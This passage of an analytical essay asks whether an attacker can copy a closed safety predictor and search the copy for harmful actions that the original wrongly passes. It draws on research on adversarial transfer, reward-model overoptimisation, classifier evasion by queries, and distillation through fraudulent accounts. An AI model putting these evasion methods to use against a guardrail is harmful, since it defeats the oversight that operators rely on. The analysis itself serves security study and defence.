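| Digits | Most effective method | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| Clothes | Same as against MetaMind | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| Clothes | Most effective method | 80.7% | 85.5% | 53.7% |

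A copy's agreement with the original on ordinary inputs is an unreliable guide to how well altered images transfer. Copies of the clothes classifier agreed with their original much less often than copies of the digit classifier did, but altered images transferred better from the clothes copies. Differences between the two tasks might explain this, although two further copies of the same digit classifier, made with other methods, show a similar reversal. One agreed with the original on 87.0% of the test images and the other on 83.4%, yet only 12.0% of the altered images transferred from the first, compared with 25.2% from the second.

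It isn't clear which of the last two columns is more relevant to a guardrail. The survey on cyber security notes that when a model has only two classes, causing any wrong answer is the same as causing a particular one. A guardrail has only two verdicts, and the supplier needs to turn "block" into "pass". The digit classifier can give nine wrong answers, so getting any of them may be easier than reversing a guardrail's verdict, while getting a particular one may be harder.

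Moshruba and Parsa also copied networks that add randomness when they read an image, so the same image can get different answers. On images of random noise, the digit version gave its most common answer only 63.6% of the time, so no copy could be expected to agree with it more often than that. With the method used against MetaMind, only 1.9% of altered images produced the intended answer, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary network. The share rose to 12.0% when the copier asked every question five times and kept the most common answer, even though the same budget then covered fewer different questions, so the randomness had mostly been hiding the network's weaknesses. The Scientist AI design of 2025 has no such randomness in its answers.

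### Models trained separately

A supplier who can't question the original at all might train its own predictor on public data and hope that the two share mistakes. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran a large test of this idea with nine kinds of attack and 181 image classifiers. Some of the classifiers were ordinary, and others were "defended", meaning that their makers had built them to resist altered images. The attacker prepared the images on one model and then tried them on others. For the small pictures in CIFAR-10, these were the average error rates:

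| Model used to prepare the images | Errors of ordinary targets | Errors of defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 5.98% | 12.28% |
| Ordinary | 77.41% | 14.82% |
| Defended (range for three models) | 20.70–28.21% | 19.43–21.28% |

Images prepared on ordinary models were very effective against other ordinary models but raised the error rate of defended ones by only 2.5 points. Images prepared on a defended model raised that rate by 7 to 9 points. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an attacker benefits from knowing whether the target is defended. These figures are averages across attacks. Depending on the attack, images prepared on ordinary models gave ordinary targets an error rate of 9% to 98%.

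An input that misleads several models won't necessarily mislead another. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports a test in which altered images misled each of the four models used to prepare them more than 99% of the time, but misled four other ordinary models, all of different designs, only 32% to 68% of the time.

Classifying network traffic is a little closer to what a guardrail does, because a disguised connection still has to function, just as a disguised proposal still has to fill the storeroom. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, studied classifiers that guess which application produced an encrypted connection from the size, direction and timing of its first 30 packets. They tried to make a connection look like one from a particular other application. Disguises designed with the help of a local classifier misled that same classifier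 89.2% to 93.9% of the time. Against separately trained classifiers with the same architecture, the rate was 5.8 to 14.4 percentage points lower.

The gap is small, but the test was generous, since the disguise could be based on all 30 packets before the first was altered. Wu and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound. When each packet had to be handled before the next was available, success averaged 33.2% on one collection of traffic and 5.6% on another.

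### How generous tests inflate transfer

Generous conditions are common in tests on images too. Wang and colleagues point out that experiments often let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels and count any wrong answer as a success. Changes that large can damage an image so much that many models misclassify it, even if the models have no particular weakness in common. They took 500 images that all the models in the comparison classified correctly, altered them with the help of one model, and tested them on three others under stricter conditions. The best of seven attack methods gave these results:

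| What counted as success | Largest change | Success on the model used | Average success on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 16 levels | 99.8% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong answer | 4 levels | 96.4% | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong answer | 16 levels | 100% | 11.7% |
| A chosen wrong answer | 4 levels | 95.0% | 0.3% |

The attack worked almost as well as before on the model used to prepare the images, so the stricter conditions mainly reduced transfer. If these rates applied to its candidates, the supplier would need between one and two verification queries per success under the first set of conditions, seven under the second and more than 300 under the last.

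By this standard, many of the higher figures come from generous tests. Moshruba and Parsa allowed changes of up to 64 levels, and the changes in the 2016 experiments were even larger. Fenaux and colleagues allowed only 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. On ImageNet, images prepared on ordinary models raised the average error rate of ordinary targets from 24.2% to 57.4%, a large increase but much smaller than the one on CIFAR-10.

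The size of the changes may also explain a disagreement about defended models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples prepared on defended models transfer better to every kind of target, while Fenaux and colleagues found that examples prepared on ordinary models transfer better to ordinary targets. The first study allowed changes of up to 16 levels, and the second allowed at most 8. Both found that examples prepared on one defended model transfer well to other defended models.

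A test of a consequence predictor could overstate the transfer rate in a similar way. Suppose the supplier starts with a change that would fill the storeroom and rewrites it until the copy passes it. If the rewritten change orders only a few extra boxes, the original predictor will probably pass it too, but the change is now harmless and shouldn't count as a success. A fair test therefore has to check that each rewritten action is still harmful.

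### How much the original's answers could add

The gap between success on the model used and success on other models gives a rough idea of how much questioning the original could help. A perfect copy would do as well as the original, and a model trained without the original's answers would do as well as any other separate model. A real copy should usually fall between the two. In the generous traffic test, there were at most about 14 points to gain, because separate classifiers already shared most of the weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' test with changes of up to 4 levels, success was 96.4% on the model used and 14.3% on the others, which leaves 82 points to gain. The original's answers could therefore help most where separately trained models have little in common, but Ojha and colleagues' results with student models suggest that a copy may get only a small part of the possible gain.

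None of these experiments measured how often a harmful action that passes a copied consequence predictor also passes the original. Two predictors that read text could have more in common than two separately trained image classifiers do, especially if both are based on the same public language model. Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that shared components can matter even under strict conditions. They tested systems that used different methods to clean up an image before passing it to the same classifier. Altered images prepared with one method got past the others 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of no more than 4 levels. The shared classifier can't fully explain this, because transfer was weak for some pairs of cleaning methods. Still, a supplier who starts from the same public model as the operator may have a copy that shares some of the original's mistakes before asking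 the original any questions.

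## What does an unlimited search on an imperfect copy find?

With a local copy, the supplier can rate millions of proposals and keep the one that looks safest. The transfer rate is how often the original passes a harmful action that the copy passes. It describes actions drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to an action selected by a search.

Suppose the supplier has six changes that would all overfill the storeroom, and the original blocks anything with an estimated risk above 5%:

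| Change | Original's estimate | Copy's error | Copy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | +2 points | 14% |
| B | 14% | −10 points | 4% |
| C | 9% | +3 points | 12% |
| D | 16% | +1 point | 17% |
| E | 11% | −1 point | 10% |
| F | 13% | +5 points | 18% |

The search selects change B, the only change that the copy passes. The copy's estimate for B also has the largest error, and the original would block B. A search for low estimates favours candidates with large downward errors, even when the copy is unbiased, as it is here because its errors add up to zero. A longer list of candidates is likely to contain larger downward errors.

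Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that someone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the simplest case, every option has a true value of zero, and each estimate contains a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate then consists entirely of error:

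| Options compared | Winner's estimate, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |

The overestimate is smaller when the options clearly differ in true value, and this still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007. The overestimate also grows slowly as the number of options, N, increases. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove that if large errors are about as rare as on a bell curve, the overestimate is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the size of the errors.

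Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. Ma and Zhao construct examples like the following. In a pool of 10,000 candidates, half are worth 1 and half are worth 0. A model predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one worthless candidate. Its R², a common measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, is 0.9995, but a search for the highest predicted value always picks that worthless candidate.

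### Searching against a gold model

The optimiser's curse means that the winner disappoints, but a longer search could still find a better candidate than a shorter one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured whether it does. They worked with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would probably like them. Asking people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so they used one model to stand in for the people:

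1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one it scored higher as preferred.
2. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of them and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. A language model wrote n answers to a prompt, and a proxy picked the one it scored highest. This is called best-of-n sampling.
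4. The gold model scored the proxy's pick.

The experiment fits the copying of a predictor better than it fits the situation it was designed to study. Gao and colleagues warn that results from a gold model may not carry over to human judgements. But a copier learns from a model's answers, so the gold model corresponds directly to the original predictor and the proxy to the copy.

As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

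$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

R is the gain in gold score over a single answer. The KL divergence measures how far the selection shifts the answers away from what the language model usually writes. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the search then works against itself. Both depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen only for illustration:

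| Candidates n | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. A searcher who goes on to a million wastes a lot of computation and loses about a fifth of the gain, but still gets a better answer than the best of ten. The gain would fall to zero only at about 200 billion candidates. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so the searcher can't find the peak by looking at the copy alone.

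Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it predicted the results well for up to 60,000. They also tried reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that the proxy scores highly. The gold score again rose and then fell, following d(α − β ln d), but this took a much larger KL divergence. Its peak was higher than with best-of-n. The stopping point therefore depends on the search method as well as on the copy.

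They suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true value X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves with an average of zero. For a candidate with score x̂, the expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, 80% of the apparent gain is real. This is the mild form of the optimiser's curse, and it makes α smaller. A longer search still finds better candidates on average, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score falls.

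Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that get worse as the search moves away from the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and a search then finds answers far too long to be useful. In the warehouse, the copy may have learned that large orders are safer when split into several deliveries. It might then approve an enormous order split into 200 deliveries, although no order in its training data had more than five.

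### The number of answers behind the copy

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Halving β to 0.1 in the illustration would move the peak from 1,400 candidates to about 200 billion and double the gain. More labels also gave better gold scores and less decline. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting 2,000 comparisons at fifty questions a day would take forty days, though the threshold might be different for a consequence predictor that returns probabilities.

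Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of the possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the searcher knows only the results of M comparisons. The expected gain Δ over a random choice then satisfies

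$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K limits the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm means that extra labels raise the ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, it is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as many labels raise it by less than 40%.

The formula also limits how much offline search is worth doing. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more candidates can't raise the ceiling. In best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the useful number of candidates is at most roughly proportional to M. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that guarantees gains of the same order when searching up to roughly √M candidates. Fifty questions a day for a year would give the copier 18,250 answers. That would support a search over between about a hundred and a few tens of thousands of candidates,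 ignoring constants that the theory doesn't settle.

This model underestimates copies in one respect. It treats values as independent, so a label gives no information about answers outside the comparisons, whereas a trained copy can apply what it has learned to new proposals. However, Aouad and colleagues also tested trained proxies, which can generalise. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. A curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gain. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M only 80.3%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the growth was clearly slow, even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

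### When the original only passes or blocks

A search can earn a high average reward without finding a change that the original predictor passes. The supplier needs one harmful change to get through, and it gains nothing from a blocked change that came close.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses a case where each candidate is either right or wrong, and a search succeeds if the highest-scoring candidate is right. For the supplier, a "right" candidate is a harmful action that the original passes, a "wrong" one is an action that it blocks, and the score is how safe the copy rates the action. The average scores of the two groups matter most in a short search, but as the search gets longer, the highest-scoring candidate eventually comes from the group with the wider spread of scores, because that group produces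 more extreme values.

If the scores follow bell curves, and the blocked actions have the lower mean but the wider spread, success first becomes more likely and then less likely. The turning point is roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{pass}} - \mu_{\text{block}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{block}} - \sigma_{\text{pass}})^2}\right)$$

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the passed actions have a spread of 1. If the blocked actions have a spread of 1.5, the turning point comes at seven candidates. At a spread of 1.25 it comes at about 3,000, and at 1.1 it comes at about 5 × 10²¹, which no search would reach. Small differences in the copy's errors can therefore determine whether a long search helps or hurts.

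If the spreads are equal and the passed actions have the higher mean, the probability of success tends to 100%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem on the inevitability of reward hacking, but it too depends on assumptions, so an unlimited search isn't bound to fail. But it can take a very long time to succeed because the original's misses are rare. Suppose the original passes one harmful action in a thousand and both groups have a spread of 1. Among a million candidates, the highest of the thousand passed actions scores about 3.2 above its group's mean, while the highest of the blocked actions scores about 4.9 above its group's mean. The copy's top pick is then more likely to be right than wrong only if the copy rates passed actions at least about 1.6 safer on average. With a billion candidates, an advantage of about 1.2 is enough.

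Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, simulated a search in which 39% of the candidates rightly passed a filter and 1% wrongly passed it. A second model ranked the candidates that passed, and its errors were five times as large for the wrongly passed ones. With 8,192 candidates, the top-ranked one had wrongly passed 99.96% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for a random choice among those that passed. In tests with language models, as the number of candidates went from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one ranking model and fell to 6.8% with another.

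A supplier that takes the copy's top-rated action could therefore do better or worse than the transfer rate, depending on how the copy's errors are distributed.

### Searching for designs with old measurements

Engineers face a similar problem when they look for a better wing or material but can't test new designs during the search. They fit a model to past measurements and search for designs the model rates highly, which is called offline model-based optimisation. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that the best designs may lie where there are few measurements, and that the search can end up in regions where the model is unreliable. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes the same danger for wings, where the search favours designs that are rare or absent in the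 training data because the model's errors make them look better than they are.

The remedies make the search more careful about unfamiliar designs:

- The wing study rejects designs that are too far from known ones, judged by the distance to the 20 nearest.
- Conservative models, introduced by Trabucco and colleagues in 2021, learn to avoid optimistic predictions for unfamiliar designs. To find such designs, the method runs a short search on an ordinary model and collects the candidates that come up.
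- Ensembles combine several models, and wide disagreement between them can serve as a warning. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) describes a related method by Fu and Levine, which gives each candidate several possible values and trains a separate model for each, to see how uncertain the prediction is.

Such remedies vary widely in how well they work. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) argues that their definitions of "unfamiliar" often depend on a particular model or search method and may miss part of the danger. Ma and Zhao tested conservative models on tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. On one task, the top picks of two such models almost never fell short of their predicted value by more than the tolerance. On another, one of two models trained with the same recipe was reliable, but the other's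 top pick fell short in 30% of searches over 100 candidates.

Testing on ordinary samples didn't reliably distinguish good models from bad ones either. Ma and Zhao compared two linear models that each overestimated about 25% of randomly chosen candidates by more than the tolerance. In searches over 1,000 candidates, one model never overestimated its top-rated candidate by that much, and the other always did. A copier who knows only the copy's average error might have either kind of model.

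For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a method that penalises unfamiliar answers kept improving with more candidates, while the ordinary method improved and then got worse. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative offline training made models exploit a reward model's errors more when they later trained against it online.

A conservative copy could also make it harder for the supplier to find the original's misses. These may well be among unusual proposals, where the original also had little training data. The copy would rate many such proposals as risky, which would exclude them from the search.

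### Correcting the copy during the search

In offline optimisation, nobody can measure a new design until the search is over, but the supplier can test changes during the search as long as it has queries left. It can use one query to submit change B, the only apparent success in the list, to the original. When it learns that the original blocks B, it can correct the copy. The next candidate is then E, which the copy itself blocks at 10%.

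Ma and Zhao tested how much it matters which predictions are corrected. They took perfect predictions for 12,000 artificial candidates, deliberately inflated some of them, and counted how many corrections it took to make the model's selections reliable again. Starting with the highest-rated candidates took between 50 and 530 corrections. Correcting candidates at random still hadn't worked after 6,400 corrections in any of the cases tested. At fifty questions a day, 530 corrections take eleven days, and 6,400 take more than four months.

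The test favoured this kind of correction because every other prediction was already perfect. When Ma and Zhao trained models from scratch on a harder set of artificial candidates, reaching the required reliability took 1,800 labels when they labelled the highest-rated candidates and 600 when they spread the labels evenly. The search had concentrated on misleading regions, so the models learned too little about the rest. A copier who uses all their labels on the candidates the copy currently rates highest could have the same problem.

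Gao and colleagues estimated what repeated correction would achieve in reinforcement learning. If a search that covers a distance d pauses at k equal intervals to retrain the proxy on fresh labels, the final gold score increases by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

This assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances from each round can be added together. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from 50 to 100. The formula can hold only up to some maximum k, and retraining doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which is already part of α. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in a controlled benchmark. The harm from excessive search tended to decrease from round to round, but the gains also shrank.

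An unlimited search on the copy therefore still depends on a limited number of queries to the original. The search can produce any number of candidates offline, but only answers from the original can show which of the copy's top-rated candidates are errors. Each correction is less informative if the original returns only a verdict.

### Searching for a plan

The contractor, who wants the best reorder points for a hundred warehouses, runs into the optimiser's curse too. Suppose the copy's estimate of a plan's yearly savings has a random error with a standard deviation of $1,000. If the contractor compares 10,000 equally good plans, the winner will appear to save about $3,900 more than it really does. A plan that looks cheap because the copy underestimates shortages could also leave several warehouses without tape.

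Bengio and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper that an AI agent with a lot of computing power for planning could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. A planner with a copied predictor could likewise amplify small errors in the predictor's forecasts, even if the planner is a person and the predictor has no goals of its own.

Even a search on a perfect copy would find plans that the original wrongly rates as good. The original's cautious estimates could provide some protection, much as a conservative model does. The contractor would miss some good plans but would be less likely to choose one that only looks safe.

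The contractor can also correct the copy without using any of the query budget, by trying the winning plan in one warehouse and seeing what happens. In one of Ma and Zhao's tests, a search guided by a model and checked against real results needed 94 real evaluations to reach its target, compared with 204 for random search. When they relied on a biased model without checking, it predicted a value of 0.43, but the actual value was 0.34. A failed trial of packing tape does little harm, but real trials are much riskier for plans whose failure would cause serious or irreversible damage.

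## When is copying cheaper than questioning the original directly?

The supplier could also skip the copy and send harmful changes straight to the original until one passes. If the original misses one harmful change in a thousand, this takes a thousand queries on average, fewer than many extraction experiments used. Copying can take more queries because a copy has to reproduce verdicts on all kinds of proposals, while the supplier may need only one harmful change to pass.

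### Finding one flaw without learning the rest

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied this problem with spam filters in mind. Their attacker has an ideal message that the filter blocks and another message that it passes, and can test any other message against the filter. Each change to the ideal message makes it less useful to the attacker. Removing the product's name, for instance, hurts a sales pitch more than removing most other words. The attacker wants the most useful message that passes, or one nearly as useful, and doesn't care how the filter treats other messages.

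For linear filters, which add up weighted features, Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows only polynomially. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter. If the features are words that are either present or absent, it is NP-hard to determine whether a given word can ever change the verdict. But an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible can still keep the number of changes within twice the minimum. They start from a message that passes and move it towards the one they would ideally send, undoing a change or replacing two changes with one whenever the result still passes.

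They tried this on two filters of their own, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could change only the words on a list:

| Words the attacker could change | Median queries, naive Bayes filter | Median queries, maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

More than half the time, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the smallest disguise possible. The medians leave out the runs that never got started, which were 16.3% of those against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% of those against the other. At fifty questions a day, 9,000 queries take six months, so an attack can be slow even if it doesn't require a full copy. Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyse, though, and they expected that knowledge of the field could reduce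 the number of queries considerably.

Direct search has a much clearer advantage when the boundary is hard to learn. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) considers filters for which either the blocked or the passed inputs form a convex set, meaning that anything between two members of the set also belongs to it. Learning such a boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but it need not take that many to find an input on the other side that is close to the one the attacker wants.

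Suppose the blocked changes form a convex set, and the cost of departing from the supplier's ideal change is the weighted sum of the adjustments to d settings. The search goes as follows:

1. The supplier picks a cost and asks about the 2d changes that spend all of it on one setting, moving that setting either up or down.
2. If the original blocks all of them, it must also block every other change at that cost or less, because each lies between the ones already tested. The supplier tries a higher cost.
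3. If one of them passes, the supplier has a candidate and tries a lower cost.

With ten settings and a lowest cost between 1 and 1,000, seven rounds, or at most 140 queries, are enough to get within 10% of that cost. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than d queries, where d is the number of settings. If the passed changes form the convex set instead, their method takes on the order of d⁵ queries, or 100,000 for ten settings, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

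The number of queries also depends on how distance from the ideal change is measured. With straight-line distance and a convex blocked set, finding a disguise within 10% of the minimum distance can take at least 1,100 queries for ten settings and about 10³⁷ for a hundred. A supplier who accepts a disguise much further from the ideal change avoids most of these queries.

*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises a later result by Vorobeychik and Li that links the two approaches. They found that if a classifier can be learned efficiently, it can also be reverse engineered efficiently.

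These theories assume a fixed original that always gives the same answer, and an attacker who knows its features and can query any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has to submit legitimate objects such as emails, and that constructing an email with a chosen set of features is generally difficult. Nobody has shown that a predictor's verdicts on text form a convex set in any features an attacker could control.

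The search may also find a change that passes without exposing a flaw in the original. If the supplier wants to order 900 boxes and the original correctly passes anything up to 300, the search will end at a harmless 300. The search helps only if, as the order shrinks, the original starts passing it while it is still harmful. Isolated misses are even harder to find. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes only two inputs, one of which the attacker already knows. The attacker can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

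### The break-even point

Suppose the supplier wants m different harmful changes that pass, and a copy costs q queries. A random direct search takes m/δ queries on average, where δ is the original's miss rate. With a copy, the supplier pays q once and then 1/π verification queries per success, where π is the transfer rate. Copying is cheaper when

$$q + \frac{m}{\pi} \;<\; \frac{m}{\delta}$$

Substituting the formula for π gives

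$$q \;<\; m\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)$$

As before, r is the share of the original's misses that the copy passes, and ε is the share of harmful actions blocked by the original that the copy passes. The right-hand side is the number of queries the copy saves.

As an illustration, take q = 6,400, the number that Papernot and colleagues used to copy MetaMind's digit classifier, and assume that it buys a copy with r = 90% and ε = 1%:

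| Original's miss rate | Direct queries per success | Verification queries per success | Copying pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 1.3 | the 270th success |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 | the 7th success |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | the 1st success |

In the middle row, seven successes take about 6,485 queries with the copy and 7,000 without it. Copying needs the most successes before it saves queries against the weakest guardrail, because direct search takes few queries per success there. At a miss rate of one in a million, a single success takes about 17,500 queries with the copy, or just under a year at fifty a day, compared with 55 years of direct search. But the assumed r is hardest to believe in this row, because the 6,400 training answers would almost certainly contain no misses.

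Even a poor copy can be useful, because security engineers have long known that a poor yes-or-no signal can guide a search. In an oracle attack, a system reveals whether each attempt is on the right track, and the attacker tries possibilities systematically, using those signals to work out the answer. ("Oracle" here doesn't mean a question-answering AI.) The signal can be wrong much of the time, since a slight correlation with the truth is often enough. The supplier has two such signals, exact answers from the original up to a quota and unreliable answers from the copy with no quota.

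A copy with r = 20% and ε = 10% would miss most of the original's flaws and pass many actions that the original blocks. It would still halve the number of queries per success, and at a miss rate of 0.1% it would save queries overall from the 13th success instead of the seventh. If training such a copy took only 640 queries, it would save queries overall from the second success, and it would need fewer in total than the more accurate 6,400-query copy up to the 11th. Training may achieve nothing below some minimum number of queries, as Gao and colleagues found for reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. No one has measured how r and ε depend on q for a consequence predictor.

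The supplier may also need only one success. If the original gives identical answers to identical questions, a change that passes once will pass again until the operator notices. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the first success takes about 1,000 queries when questioning the original directly and 6,412 with the better copy.

### When direct search learns from each verdict

The rule so far compares copying with blind guessing. If an adaptive search takes s queries per success, s replaces 1/δ, and copying takes fewer queries when q + m/π < m·s. With s = 140, the limit for ten settings and a convex blocked set, the 6,400-query copy saves queries only from the 51st success at a miss rate of 0.1%. At a miss rate of one in a million, it never saves queries, because verification alone takes 11,000 queries per success, compared with 140 for the adaptive search.

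If the adaptive search works, it therefore reverses the result for the most accurate original. A low miss rate makes the search less likely to work. An original that misses one harmful action in a million might have a few isolated flaws, which can't be located from its verdicts on nearby actions. It might instead have a slightly misplaced threshold, which an adaptive search could find quickly. The miss rate alone doesn't show which kind of flaw the original has.

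A supplier with some queries left can also combine the methods by using the copy to find a promising change, then adjusting that change based on the original's outputs. This could take fewer verification queries than submitting unrelated candidates one after another.

### What the count leaves out

Some queries are riskier than others. At a miss rate of 0.1%, a random direct search produces 999 blocked harmful proposals for each success, while the better copy reduces this to about 11. If the operator suspends an account after 20 such blocks, the chance of a success before the suspension is about 2% with the direct search and 82% with the copy. The copy could then be worth its 6,400 queries for a single success, if the training questions look like ordinary business. Nelson and colleagues note a related weakness of their search, which starts from the change the attacker wants and so makes the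 attacker's intentions easier to infer.

Copying also costs money beyond the price of the queries. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, seven successes would cost 70 cents by direct search and 65 cents with the copy. The five cents saved wouldn't pay for training the copy, let alone for searching millions of candidates. Even a million direct queries would cost only $100. At prices like these, copying makes sense only if the operator limits the number of queries or reacts to suspicious ones.

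The original may change before the copy is ready. At fifty questions a day, collecting 6,400 answers takes more than four months. If the operator retrains the predictor every month, the answers come from several versions, and the copy matches none of them exactly. Meanwhile, a direct search at a miss rate of 0.1% would find one or two misses a month, although a retrained original might no longer pass them. Lowd and Meek left open how well their attack would work against a frequently retrained filter.

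### Using an open model instead

Anyone can download an open-weight model and question it without limit, so the supplier or the contractor could use one as a predictor without copying a closed model. How much a copy adds depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January. On its capability index, the gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had estimated a lag of around three months. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December 2026.

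The gap may be larger than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds it almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though poor hosting of open models may inflate the private figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity than Epoch's general average. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap could grow to nine months, partly because American companies had made it harder to distil their models. If so, the value of an open model depends partly on its developer's ability to distil American models, although several Chinese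 developers deny relying on this.

Waiting is a serious alternative for the contractor, who wants good forecasts. Collecting 6,400 answers at fifty a day takes about as long as the average gap, so by the time the copy is finished, a new open model may be as capable as the original was when the contractor began. A nine-month gap would leave time for about 13,500 questions. AISI, the UK institute, describes the gap in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare. Limits on a general-purpose predictor may likewise delay misuse by months rather than prevent it. This comparison with open models fails if the original has information that general models lack, such as confidential test results. General benchmarks also don't measure how well a model forecasts harm.

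The supplier gains less from waiting, because it needs a model that shares the original's mistakes, not a more capable one. Suppose an open model passes 50% of the harmful actions that the original misses and 5% of those it blocks. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the open model takes about 101 verification queries per success and no training queries. The copy, trained with 6,400 queries, takes 12 per success. It therefore saves 89 per success and uses fewer queries overall from the 73rd success instead of the seventh. At a miss rate of one in a million, the open model needs about 100,000 queries per success, and the copy again uses fewer overall from the first success, if it is as faithful as assumed.

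## Which restrictions make copying harder?

If each account has a quota of fifty questions a day, a supplier needs more than four months to collect 6,400 answers with one account, but only one day with 128 accounts. A quota therefore protects the original only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same person. Every other restriction has a similar weakness, and most also make the predictor less useful to honest customers.

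### Quotas and false accounts

Large-scale use of false accounts is apparently already common. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and improve their own models. These are Anthropic's figures about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations.

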